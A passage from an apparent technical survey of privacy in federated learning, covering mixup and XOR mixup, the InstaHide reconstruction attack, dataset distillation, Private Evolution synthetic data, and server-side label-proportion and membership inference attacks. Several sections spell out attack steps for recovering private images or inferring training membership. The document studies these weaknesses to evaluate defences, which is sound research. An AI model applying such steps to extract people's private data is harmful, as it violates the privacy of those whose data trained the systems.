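where ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the two raw images. The second term depends only on the dataset. Doubling λ adds ln 2 to the score and tripling it adds ln 3, whatever an attacker can or cannot recover. The published scores for handwritten digits follow this pattern to the third decimal place.

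| Printed λ | Published score | Change from λ = 0.1 | λ that fits the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.163 | −2.302 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 4.465 | – | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.158 | 0.693 (ln 2) | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.564 | 1.099 (ln 3) | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 5.852 | 1.387 (ln 4) | 0.4 |
| 0.499 | 6.055 | 1.590 | 0.49 |

The first and last rows of the table fit λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.49 rather than the printed values. At λ = 0.001, the score would have been −0.14. The results for clothing images and two sets of colour photographs change by the same amounts, so the column headings are probably wrong.

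Like the distance measure that gives a photographic negative the highest score, this score can be high even when the original image is recoverable. An attacker who knows b and λ can subtract (1 − λ)b from the upload and divide by λ to recover a, apart from rounding. This works at every λ, including those with the highest scores.

For inverse mixup, the published score is higher still, rising from 4.639 at λ = 0.1 to 9.366 in the last column. The score at λ = 0.1 means the inverse mixtures are only about 19% further from the raw images than the uploads are. The score then rises steeply because the denominator of w contains the factor 1 − 2λ. At λ = 0.49, the four weights are about 13, 12.5, −12.5 and −12, so the pixel values are enormous and the result is far from any real image, as it would be if the server simply multiplied an image by 13.

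The high privacy scores and the high accuracies also come from different settings. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy at λ = 0.1 but obtained their best privacy scores close to λ = 0.5, and they left the trade-off between privacy and accuracy to future work. Seo and colleagues later repeated both sets of results and added a differential privacy formula for mixup. That formula applies to equal blending with Gaussian noise, and the accuracy results used neither.

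### Combining images bit by bit

Seo and colleagues suggested replacing both kinds of mixing with XOR, an operation on bits that is common in ciphers. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Applying the same image twice cancels it, so (A ⊕ B) ⊕ B = A.

*XOR Mixup* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses this property. Suppose the server has too few images of the digit 5. A device takes one of its 5s, A, and one of its 2s, B, and uploads A ⊕ B. The server combines this with a 2 of its own, B′, to get A ⊕ B ⊕ B′. Since B and B′ are different drawings of the same digit, they cancel only partly, and the result is a noisy version of A. The server adds such images to its dataset until the labels are balanced, trains a model once and sends it out.

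In tests with three devices and one scarce digit, this gave 91.5% to 95.8% accuracy, depending on the digit. A similar scheme with ordinary mixup reached 95.3% to 96.9%, federated learning reached 82.9% to 85.1%, and a model trained alone reached 87.4% to 91.2%.

XOR hides image A perfectly from the server if B is a one-time pad, a string of random bits that the device uses once and keeps secret, because A ⊕ B is then equally likely to be any string. In this scheme, however, B is a handwritten 2, and most of its pixels are zero. XOR with zero leaves a pixel unchanged, so the strokes of the 5 appear at full brightness in the upload wherever they cross the background of the 2. The upload looks like two digits drawn on top of each other, with scrambled pixels only where the strokes overlap.

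The server must also recover something close to A, or the images would be useless for training. The decoded image matches A exactly wherever B and B′ have the same value, including all the background they share. A closer match between the two 2s gives the server both better training data and a better copy of the private image.

Shin and colleagues can also average several images with the same label before encoding them. Averaging discards detail about each image, but it also reduced accuracy, from 95.1% to 92.8% in one setting with up to five images averaged. The accuracy figures for single scarce digits come from the version without averaging, where A and B are both raw images.

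Shin and colleagues again measure privacy by distance, using a technique that places images on a map according to how different they are. Their XOR images have average scores of 2,117 to 3,030, compared with 1,248 to 2,096 for mixup, and they conclude that XOR preserves more privacy. But distance is especially misleading for XOR. Two almost identical greys, 127 and 128, are 01111111 and 10000000 in binary, and XOR combines them into 11111111, or pure white. A barely visible difference between B and B′ can therefore change a pixel of A as much as possible, which adds a lot of distance without making the digit's shape any harder to recognise.

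*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) lists these schemes alongside FedMix, in which clients send and receive averages of their local data. An average of many images hides each one much better than a blend of two does. But if a client publishes an average before and after adding one image, someone could still recover that image by subtraction, as with the two salary announcements.

### How researchers broke InstaHide

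The best-studied attacks target *InstaHide* (Huang, Song, Li and Arora, 2020), a more elaborate relative of mixup, also designed to let several parties train on disguised images. It won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. A client blends each private image with another private image and several public ones, typically for a total of four or six, using random weights. It then flips the sign of each pixel value at random, after scaling the values so that they lie on both sides of zero. The client repeats this with fresh random choices in every pass through the data.

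Huang and colleagues reported only a small loss of accuracy. They argued that an attacker would have to search through all combinations of public images, and published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge in under an hour. The attack has the following steps:

1. The attacker takes the absolute value of every pixel. This undoes the random flipping, since a value and its negative have the same absolute value. The original signs are lost, but the flips no longer hide anything.
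2. A neural network compares pairs of encodings and judges whether they contain the same private image. The attackers trained it on encodings they had made themselves, and it was right 91% of the time on new pairs.
3. The attacker groups the encodings by private image. A second network compares each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raises the accuracy to 96%. A matching algorithm then assigns every encoding to exactly two groups.
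4. The attacker reads the weights of the private images from the labels, because InstaHide blends the labels in the same proportions. If both images have the same label, the attacker simply assumes equal weights.
5. Each encoding now gives an equation for every pixel, with the private pixels as unknowns and the public images as noise. The attacker searches for the private images that leave the least noise unexplained.

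The attack produced nearly identical copies of all 100 images. The attackers could check this because the InstaHide software used a predictable random-number generator, and they recovered the originals through a separate attack on that generator. The main attack does not depend on this flaw. It worked equally well on two standard sets of small colour photographs, taking about two hours on a graphics processor and two on an ordinary processor.

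Stronger settings did not help. Blending in more public images makes the attack more accurate, because the sum of many unrelated images behaves more like random noise and averages out. Releasing only one encoding of each image prevents the grouping step, so Carlini and colleagues devised another attack for that case. A neural network guesses the missing signs, much as similar networks colour black-and-white photographs. The attacker then looks for the public images in the blend and subtracts them one by one. In a test on 100 encodings, each with three public images, the attack found all three in 69% of cases and at least two in 85%. The attacker needs the public image collection, which InstaHide's threat model allows.

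Huang and colleagues acknowledged the attack in a revised version of their paper and said their security analysis "may need some revisions". They also described InstaHide as a lightweight method not meant to match the strength of standard encryption. That aim is reasonable, but the attack recovered the images almost perfectly in a few hours of computing, so even a modest claim of protection does not hold.

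Later theoretical work strengthened the case against InstaHide. *On InstaHide, Phase Retrieval, and Sparse Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Li et al., 2020), co-written by InstaHide co-designer Zhao Song, gives an algorithm that provably recovers private images from the encodings and the public images. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) proves that when each encoding contains two private images, an attacker can recover all of them exactly from a number of encodings that grows only slightly faster than the number of private images. Both proofs assume that pixel values are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of real photographs, so they complement the practical attack rather than replace it.

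Carlini and colleagues also proved that if a model can learn from encoded data at all, the encoding cannot have the perfect secrecy of encryption. An attacker can construct two datasets of n examples that differ in one example but not in its label, and tell their encodings apart slightly more often than chance. The guaranteed advantage is only about 1/(3n), or 0.07 percentage points for 500 images, which is too small to matter much to a patient.

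A second theorem shows that an attacker has a much larger advantage against schemes that encode images separately from their labels. If models can learn many unrelated labels from the encodings, such as whether a photograph shows an animal or was taken outdoors, the attacker can combine their predictions to tell which of two images an encoding contains. Neither theorem shows that an attacker can always reconstruct an image. To demonstrate reconstruction, Carlini and colleagues rely on the attacks themselves.

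### Which attacks work on plain mixup

An attacker with plain mixup images can turn them into InstaHide encodings by randomly flipping the signs of their pixels. Any attack on InstaHide therefore works on plain mixup too, as long as the images, weights and number of blends are the same. In practice the attacker would skip this step, because the original signs make the problem easier.

If an image appears in several blends, recovering it can be simple arithmetic. Suppose a device blends three images in pairs at λ = 0.4 and uploads

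u₁ = 0.4a + 0.6b, u₂ = 0.4b + 0.6c and u₃ = 0.4c + 0.6a.

Three equations determine three unknowns, and the solution for the first image is

a = (0.16u₁ − 0.24u₂ + 0.36u₃) / 0.28.

To explain their attack, Carlini and colleagues leave out sign flips and solve the same kind of system by least squares. Public images add noise to their system. Oh and colleagues' scheme uses no public images, and its server has λ and the label of each component, so the solution would be exact apart from rounding.

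Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can find blends that share an image by multiplying two blends pixel by pixel and adding up the results. If the images have an average value of zero and little in common, this sum is close to zero for unrelated blends and clearly positive for blends that share an image. They concluded that mixup is insecure whenever an image appears in more than one blend.

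Most images in Oh and colleagues' experiments appeared only once, though, so this attack would have recovered few of them. If a device chooses 50 random pairs from its 500 images, the blends contain about 91 different images. An attacker would have 50 equations for 91 unknowns, which in general have no unique solution. Some small groups may still be solvable. For example, if a device blends the same two images twice with their weights swapped, inverse mixup returns the raw images exactly. Oh and colleagues avoid this by combining only blends from different devices, but a curious server can ignore that rule and apply inverse mixup to every pair of blends it holds.

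A single blend is also unsafe if the attacker has a collection that includes one of the two images. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this for blends with public images. The attacker multiplies the blend by each candidate, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results. For a blend of four small colour photographs, their bounds suggest a sum of about 0.04 or less for an unrelated photograph and about 0.24 for one in the blend. With a million public photographs, this test takes about four million steps, while trying every combination of three would take roughly 10¹⁸.

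The same test works as membership inference on a blend of two private images. An insurer that already has a patient's scan could check whether a hospital's upload contains it. If it does, the insurer can subtract it and see the other patient's scan.

The remaining case is an image that appears in only one blend, mixed with another private image that the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues rate the security of this case as "Maybe". They thought it might be safe for varied photographs but doubted that handwritten digits were diverse enough, and left the question open. Training on only one blend of each image also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20%. Their question concerns blends in which neither image dominates, and InstaHide caps the weights to prevent either from doing so. Any safety there would not extend to λ = 0.1, which Oh and colleagues used for their accuracy results,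 because at that setting the server can make out one of the images without any attack.

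## Synthetic data in place of private seed samples

Since blended images still contain the originals, a client might instead upload artificial images that resemble its private data without copying it. To be more useful than public images, these must be derived from the private data, and that process can pass on details of single examples along with the general pattern. In the extreme case, a generator memorises its training images and reproduces them. The generator that Jeong and colleagues shared among devices had no safeguard against this. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that text generated by a language model can also reveal a significant amount about the real records it was based on, even to someone who sees only the text.

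### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a few artificial examples that train a model almost as well. It differs from knowledge distillation, which shrinks a model. The original version trains a model on artificial images, measures its error on the real ones, changes the pixels of the artificial images to reduce that error, and repeats. An early experiment reduced the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 to 100 artificial images. Newer versions record how a model's parameters change at each step of training on the real data, then adjust the artificial images until the parameters of a model trained on them change in the same way.

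Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Turning Black Box into White Box* that a distilled dataset that reproduces a private model's training path reveals the model. Distilled images tend to look like noise, which had encouraged the belief that they protect privacy. The attacker in the paper has the distilled images and a collection of similar public images, and first works out how the owner made the distilled set. To do this, the attacker distils datasets with 20 combinations of method and network type, records how the error falls when a model trains on each, and trains a classifier on those curves. The classifier identified the right combination more than 75% of the time in most tests, compared with 5% for guessing.

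The attacker then trains a network on the distilled images, producing a near copy of the private model in which the attacker can read every internal value. A second classifier uses those values for membership inference. With a distilled version of CIFAR-10 that trained models to only 54.6% accuracy, the classifier flagged 3.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a version that trained models to 83.2% accuracy, it flagged 74.8%. When the classifier was given only the copied model's final outputs, the share of members it flagged in one test fell from 53.1% to 3.3%.

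These rates are far higher than the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues achieved against ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but the test may not have measured membership. Chen and colleagues distilled 80% of the training photographs and put the other 20% into the attacker's collection as "the member samples". By that description, the supposed members were not used in the distillation. The non-members presumably came from CINIC-10, the other collection the attacker used. If so, the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart.

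In the last stage, the attacker tries to recover images by training a generator on the public collection and using the copied model to steer it towards the private data. Chen and colleagues count an image as recovered if a model trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, which happened for up to 95% of images. Any convincing picture of a ship would pass this test, whether or not it resembled a private photograph. The experiment therefore shows that distilled data can guide a generator towards images of the right class, but not that it can recover particular private images.

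### Distilling across several clients

In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025), clients distil a dataset together. The server sends one set of random images to every client. Each client computes its model's gradients on these images and on a batch of its real ones, adjusts the artificial images to bring the gradients closer together, and sends the adjusted images back. The server averages them and starts another round. With five clients and 50 images per class, models trained on the result reached 53.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% when the data was distilled in one place. On German traffic signs they reached 71.1%, compared with 75.6%.

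An honest-but-curious server can use this process to estimate the client's private batch. It has the images it sent and the changes the client returned, and Arazzi and colleagues assume that it also has the initial parameters of the client's model. The server starts with random guesses at the batch, calculates how they would have changed the artificial images, and adjusts the guesses until the calculated changes match the real ones.

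The attack's mean squared error on normalised images was 0.245 for handwritten digits and 0.80 for CIFAR-10 photographs. If the pixels were normalised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as is usual, a plain grey image would have an error of about 1 and an unrelated image about 2. On that scale, the attack recovered much of the digits but little of the photographs.

As a defence, each client moves some of each label's probability onto randomly chosen wrong labels before computing its gradients. A picture of a cat might count as 80% cat, with the rest spread over truck, frog and horse. The server doesn't know which labels the client picked, so its calculation no longer matches the client's. The error rose to 1.575 on digits and 1.92 on CIFAR-10, close to the score of an unrelated image, and accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point.

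Arazzi and colleagues describe this as a form of local differential privacy and write the share of probability as ε, but it isn't the ε in the definition of differential privacy. They calculate no bound on how much one image can change the upload, and the client adds no noise calibrated to such a bound. The defence stopped the attack they tried, on a network simplified to help the attacker, but it remains unclear what a server could do if it treated the random labels as additional unknowns to solve for.

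### Private Evolution

One way to get a guarantee is to train the generator itself with noisy gradients, so that everything it later produces counts as post-processing. That requires access to the generator's internals, which many companies don't give, and phones are too small to train a large generator anyway. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, avoided training altogether with a method called Private Evolution:

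1. The server draws a set of candidates from a public generator, one trained only on public data.
2. Each private example casts a vote for the candidate nearest to it. To measure nearness, a neural network turns every image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar content.
3. The data holder adds Gaussian noise to every vote count and discards counts below a threshold.
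4. The server picks winners at random in proportion to their noisy counts. The generator produces variations of them, which become the candidates for the next round.

The private examples affect the result only through the votes, so adding noise to the votes is enough to protect everything produced from them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that the private data never enters the generator, so the company that runs the generator need not be trusted.

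Suppose that 1,000 clients have one vote each, so the sensitivity is 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the textbook formula gives noise with a standard deviation of

√(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) / 1 ≈ 4.8.

The exact condition needs only 3.7, so 4.8 is more than enough. In 95% of rounds, a candidate with 100 votes will show a count between about 90 and 110, and one with 3 votes will show a count between about −7 and 13, much like a candidate with no votes. If the server discards counts below 20, it will keep the candidate with 100 votes, while the one with 3 votes has about a 0.02% chance of being kept.

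Over eleven rounds with this noise, the total ε is about 2.8 at the same δ under exact accounting for Gaussian noise, or 11 under the basic composition rule. Keeping the total ε at 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 12.4 in each round. With that much noise, a count of 100 still stands out, but a count of 20 no longer does.

Lin and colleagues tested Private Evolution on CIFAR-10, with one image as the unit of privacy and a generator trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They measured quality by how closely the set of generated images matched the set of real ones. For the same quality, Private Evolution needed ε = 0.67, while the best earlier method, which trained the generator with noise, needed ε = 32. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.67 means that a result can at most double an attacker's odds, while the bound at ε = 32 is too loose to give a meaningful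 guarantee.

### Federated text generation

In a federated version, the clients add the noise themselves. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) combines a small amount of noise from each client with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the uploads. With 1,000 clients, each adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15 to give the total noise a standard deviation of 4.8. The total is as accurate as if a trusted server had added the noise. However, a single vote would be obvious in an individual upload, so the privacy guarantee fails if someone bypasses the secure aggregation.

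Hou and colleagues ran 11 rounds of voting with 1,250 clients. They then used the winning texts as examples for LLaMA-2, a public language model, to imitate in generating two million more. This expansion caused no additional privacy loss because LLaMA-2 received only the noisy results. The server trained DistilGPT2, a language model small enough for a phone, on the synthetic text. The privacy guarantee covers everything a client contributes, with δ = 0.000003 and a total ε of 1.29 or 7.58.

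PrE-Text did better on all four datasets than two federated training methods in which clients add noise to their model updates. Those methods sent 82 million numbers in each direction per client per round, for 100 rounds, while PrE-Text sent about 800,000 down and at most 2,048 up. A client could also rewrite each private text with a language model and upload the noisy paraphrase, which is the nearest equivalent of an altered seed sample. This did worse than ignoring the private data. On job adverts, it predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word) with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a model trained only on public web text. Paraphrases can't be summed, so secure aggregation doesn't help and each client must add the full amount of noise.

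Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, made fuller use of the clients' feedback. In their method, POPri, a language model writes ten candidates for each of 1,800 prompts. Clients score every candidate by its average similarity to their own text, clip the vector of scores to a norm of at most 1, and add noise. For each prompt, the server pairs the highest-scoring candidate with a middling one and trains the language model to prefer the former. The model therefore also learns from lower-scoring candidates, which Private Evolution discards.

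The table shows how often DistilGPT2 predicted the next token correctly. The first four rows come from the PrE-Text experiments at ε = 1.29, and the last two from the POPri experiments at ε = 1.

| Private text | No private data | Best private training on devices | Private Evolution | POPri | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 70.2% | 70.3% | 71.8% | – | 73.0% |
| Forum posts | 66.1% | 66.5% | 67.2% | – | 68.4% |
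| Microblogs | 66.9% | 66.7% | 68.0% | – | 68.9% |
| Coding questions | 63.3% | 64.5% | 65.0% | – | 68.0% |
| Biology abstracts | 60.6% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 68.4% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

Some of PrE-Text's advantage over training on devices comes from the large language model rather than from the votes. On job adverts, DistilGPT2 reached 69.5% after training on public web text, 70.2% once LLaMA-2 had expanded that text, and 71.8% with PrE-Text, so about a third of the gain needed no private data. Private training on devices started from the 69.5% model, without the text LLaMA-2 added. In the last two rows, "no private data" means DistilGPT2 without further training, so the two effects can't be separated there.

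Hou and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the PrE-Text results. The private datasets predate LLaMA-2, so its training data may have included the test texts. The POPri tests avoided this problem by using abstracts and speeches published after the training cutoff of the language model they used.

POPri's accuracy was the same at ε = 7 as at ε = 1, probably because the noise is small compared with the combined scores of tens of thousands of clients. But each "client" in these tests was a single abstract or speech. A person who had written ten abstracts would count as ten clients, and the guarantee for that person would be correspondingly weaker.

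POPri also moves a lot of computation to the server. In one comparison with 1,000 clients per round, it used 13,548 seconds of server GPU time per round, compared with 326 for Private Evolution. Each client needed 0.01 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for ordinary federated learning.

Repeated rounds are awkward when phones are often offline. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) requires users to take part only twice. Each user holds one text, which is the unit of privacy. The user's device computes the text's embedding, compresses it and finds which cell of a random grid it falls into. The first phase identifies the cells that many users share. In the second, users in those cells contribute their embeddings to a noisy average for each cell, and a model turns each average back into text. The quality was comparable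 to that of the best method for centrally held data. The scheme relies on two servers that don't collude.

### Rare groups and unsuitable generators

Noise that hides one client also hides a small group of clients. In most of the PrE-Text datasets, a client has up to eight texts and can give all its votes to one candidate, so the sensitivity is 8. Over 11 rounds at ε = 1.29, the exact accounting requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 84 votes. Ten clients who write about the same unusual subject can give a candidate at most 80 votes, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise. Hou and colleagues set the threshold at about 103 votes for ε = 1.29 and about 17 for ε = 7.58. At ε = 1.29, at least a tenth of the candidates that receive no votes pass the threshold because of noise alone.

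Clients are also limited to voting for texts the generator produces. Hou, Wang and colleagues give the example of a client whose texts are all in Spanish and a public model that generates only English. The client still has to score the English candidates, and its scores may reinforce a model that is useless to it. On-device training avoids this problem because the model learns directly from the Spanish text.

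The loss of accuracy can be large. Lin and colleagues used their ImageNet generator to imitate Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting the spread of breast cancer. A classifier trained on the synthetic images was 79.6% accurate at ε = 7.58. Earlier work that trained the generator on the private images with noise had reached 91.1% accuracy at ε = 10, a slightly weaker privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) proposes replacing the generator with a simulator in fields where no public model fits. It also reports that Microsoft and Apple have adopted Private Evolution.

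Running more rounds is a poor remedy because each one uses up privacy. *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that starts with pizza reviews and is unlikely to reach Chinese or Japanese restaurants, however often it paraphrases them. The method spends a tenth of the privacy budget on a noisy table of the private texts' attributes, then uses the table and 50 unprotected donated texts to prompt the generator at the start. This produced better text in fewer rounds than ordinary Private Evolution. In the experiments, however, a commercial language model read the private texts to fill in the table. The differential privacy guarantee covers the published data but not what that model's operator could see.

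Differential privacy permits an output that closely resembles one person's unusual story, provided it would have been nearly as likely without that person's data. An attacker learns little from such a coincidence, but the person may still find it alarming. To address this concern, Bao and colleagues add a separate guarantee that, with high probability, no output closely resembles a text that has few others like it. This protects people with unusual stories by leaving those stories out of the synthetic data, so a model trained on that data will serve them poorly.

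### Auditing synthetic text

Auditors who attack a model directly often plant strange strings of text, called canaries, in its training data because their effect on the model is easy to detect. *The Canary's Echo* found that these canaries work poorly when the auditor sees only the synthetic text the model generates, because stranger canaries influence that text less. An audit of synthetic text that used only strange strings could therefore pass a dataset that leaks details of more ordinary records.

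Aketi and colleagues' audit of Private Evolution detected the most leakage when users held random strings and the server planted similar strings among the candidates. This gave a lower limit on ε of about 1.1, against a theoretical 1.695. Hardly any genuine user votes for gibberish, so almost nothing but the added noise obscures the planted user's votes. With natural text, other users' votes vary from round to round and act as extra noise. Exact copies of a user's own texts gave a lower limit of only about 0.37.

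Private Evolution lets the server choose the list of candidates, so it can plant candidates like these without breaking the protocol. A server could also choose them more cleverly, so the gap between 0.37 and 1.695 is not a safety margin.

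## What model outputs reveal about labels and membership

In federated distillation with a public dataset, clients do not share any images, even synthetic ones. Each client uploads only its model's outputs on examples that everyone already has. But these outputs still reveal something about the client's private training data, because a model tends to favour classes that were common in its training data and to be more confident on examples it trained on than on similar new ones.

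Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, demonstrated the first tendency with a classifier trained on a selection of CIFAR-10 photographs that contained too many cats and trucks. They averaged its output probabilities over 500 test images of each class. For images of horses, the average was 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat", 0.07 for "truck" and about 0.02 for each of the other seven classes. Horses don't look like trucks, so the 0.07 reflects the training data more than the images.

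### Estimating a client's label proportions

An honest-but-curious server can use this bias to estimate how much of a client's data has each label. It chooses public examples with about the same number from each class and averages the client's output probabilities over all of them:

p̂ = (1/|D|) · Σ softmax(z(x)), summed over every x in D,

where D is the chosen set, z(x) is the list of scores that the client's model gives to example x, and softmax is the step that converts scores into probabilities. The classes need to be balanced because extra horses in D would raise the estimate for horses whatever the client held.

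Suppose a client's private data is 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% horses, and the server uses 100 public images of each. The client's average outputs might look like this:

| | Cat | Truck | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| On cat images | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| On truck images | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| On horse images | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Server's estimate (average of the rows above) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
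| True proportions | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimate and the truth is about 0.02. The estimate is biased towards equal shares because the model assigns most of the probability on each image to its correct class. A model that classified every public image correctly with full confidence would give exactly one-third for each class and reveal nothing about the true shares. The attack therefore depends on the model's errors and uncertainty, which are common when a client has little data. On CIFAR-10, models that clients trained alone were only 23% to 55% accurate, depending on how unevenly the labels were distributed.

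Shi and colleagues tested the attack on three federated distillation systems with ten clients each. In FedMD, clients train on the public dataset before their own data, and the server averages their outputs. In DS-FL, the server sharpens the average so that it favours the leading classes more strongly. In Cronus, the server uses an average that limits the influence of outliers. All three servers receive each client's outputs separately, so the averaging method does not hide those outputs from the server.

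The private data came from CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Purchase (shopping records). A fifth of each dataset served as the public examples, except in one test that paired private CIFAR-10 photographs with public ones from CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes. The parameter α controlled how evenly labels were spread across clients. At α = 10, every client had a fairly even mix, while at α = 0.1 most of a client's data fell into a few classes. The table gives the average divergence for FedMD / DS-FL / Cronus after the server averaged its estimates over ten rounds.

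| Private data | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.10 / 0.08 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.08 / 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.05 / 0.06 |
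| Purchase | 0.08 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.64 / 0.14 / 0.14 |

Shi and colleagues compare these figures with randomly drawn proportions, which gave 0.42, 0.66 and 1.93 on CIFAR-10. Random proportions are a weak baseline when the true ones are nearly even. A server that ignored the outputs and assumed equal shares would average about 0.05 at α = 10, so the attack gained little there, and nothing with CIFAR-100 as public data. At α = 1, equal shares would give about 0.5, and the attack did far better in every test. At α = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the attack's largest error on any label averaged 14 to 18 percentage points, compared with 57 for random proportions. The attack therefore reveals most about clients with unusual data, whose label proportions are also the most revealing.

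FedMD usually leaked the least. Shi and colleagues attribute this to its initial training on labelled public data, which makes each model overfit less to its private data. The advantage nearly disappeared when the public photographs came from CIFAR-100.

### Earlier membership attacks and their need for similar data

Most earlier membership attacks on federated distillation came from other clients. In FD-Leaks, as Shi and colleagues describe it, a malicious client uses its own model as a stand-in for the others. It trains a classifier to distinguish members from non-members using that model's outputs, then applies the classifier to outputs that concern another client. The attack's accuracy reached 75% on CIFAR-100. MIA-FedDL, another attack by clients, reached 67%. GradDiff, which either a client or the server can run, reached 67% and 79% on CIFAR-10 against two other distillation systems.

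MIA-FedDL and GradDiff train shadow models on a separate dataset, and FD-Leaks relies on the attacker's own private data. Bai and colleagues explain that shadow training assumes the attacker has data distributed like the target's. Such data is hard to get in collaborative training, where one hospital may hold mostly healthy scans and another mostly tumours. Shi and colleagues found that reference models trained on differently distributed data could not separate members from non-members. They did not run the three older attacks for comparison, so it is unclear how badly those attacks would perform when clients' data differ.

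### Two membership attacks by the server

Shi and colleagues adapted the version of the likelihood-ratio attack that needs only models trained without the target example. The server uses it to test whether a particular client trained on that example, and must already have the example and its label.

The co-op attack uses the other clients' models for comparison:

1. The server adds the target to the public examples for the round, and every client returns its outputs.
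2. The server estimates each client's label proportions with the attack above.
3. It keeps the clients whose estimated proportions are close to those of the client under attack, with a divergence below 0.1.
4. It puts these clients' probabilities for the target's correct label on the usual scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a bell curve to them.
5. If the value for the client under attack is unusually high on that curve, the server flags the target as a member.

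This requires no extra training, but it fails if few clients have similar data. It also assumes that the other clients did not train on the target.

The distillation-based attack makes its own models for comparison:

1. The server again adds the target to the public examples and collects the client's outputs.
2. It picks a random 80% of the public examples, leaving out the target, and trains a copy of the client's model on the client's outputs for them.
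3. It repeats this with other random selections until it has 32 copies.
4. It compares the client's confidence on the target with that of the copies, using the same bell-curve test.

The copies imitate the general behaviour of the client's model, including its bias towards common labels, but have not trained on the target directly. Suppose their log-odds for the correct label average 1 (a probability of about 73%), with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the client's model gives that label log-odds of 3.5 (about 97%), it is about three standard deviations more confident than the copies, which would be rare for a non-member.

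The next table shows the percentage of members that the distillation-based attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, again for FedMD / DS-FL / Cronus. Random flagging would find 0.1%.

| Private data | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4 / 19.4 / 14.4 | 8.1 / 11.3 / 5.8 | 2.1 / 3.7 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as public data | 1.5 / 10.9 / 5.5 | 0.9 / 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
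| CINIC-10 | 3.1 / 4.2 / 3.9 | 2.4 / 3.6 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.9 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Purchase | 0.8 / 1.3 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 1.7 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 1.2 / 1.2 |

The co-op attack, tested only at α = 10, found 5.8% to 6.7% of members on CIFAR-10, about 1.8% on CINIC-10, and 0.3% to 1.7% on the other two datasets. The highest figure in the table, 19.4%, is more than twice what Carlini and colleagues found when they attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 models directly. Each client here had only about 4,000 photographs, which probably made the photographs easier to memorise.

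Uneven labels made membership harder to infer, because a model trained mostly on cats is confident about cats in general, including those it wasn't trained on. FedMD generally leaked the least here too, because its clients train on all the public examples in the first round, including any targets the server has added. But it leaked the most on Fashion-MNIST.

Shi and colleagues say Cronus leaks less than DS-FL because it uses probabilities instead of raw scores, which makes a client's model harder to copy. This is weak protection at best, because taking the logarithm of each probability recovers the raw scores, apart from a constant added to all of them and any detail lost to rounding. An attacker who did this first might remove much of Cronus's advantage over DS-FL.

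The distillation-based attack was right 59% to 70% of the time against FedMD on CIFAR-10, although an earlier test by Shao and colleagues had suggested that FedMD leaks almost nothing. In that test, a classifier trained on examples with known membership was right 51.75% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. The same kind of attack was right 65.50% of the time against federated learning, where the attacker could also use gradients and the model's internal values. The two studies used different models and public data, but the later results show that attacks on FedMD can be more accurate than the earlier test found.

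### What the server has to control

These attacks require the server to see each client's outputs separately and to choose the public examples for each round. Servers in these systems normally do both, so Shi and colleagues still call this server honest-but-curious. Secure aggregation would block the attacks in this form, but it would be hard to combine with an average like Cronus's that has to identify outliers.

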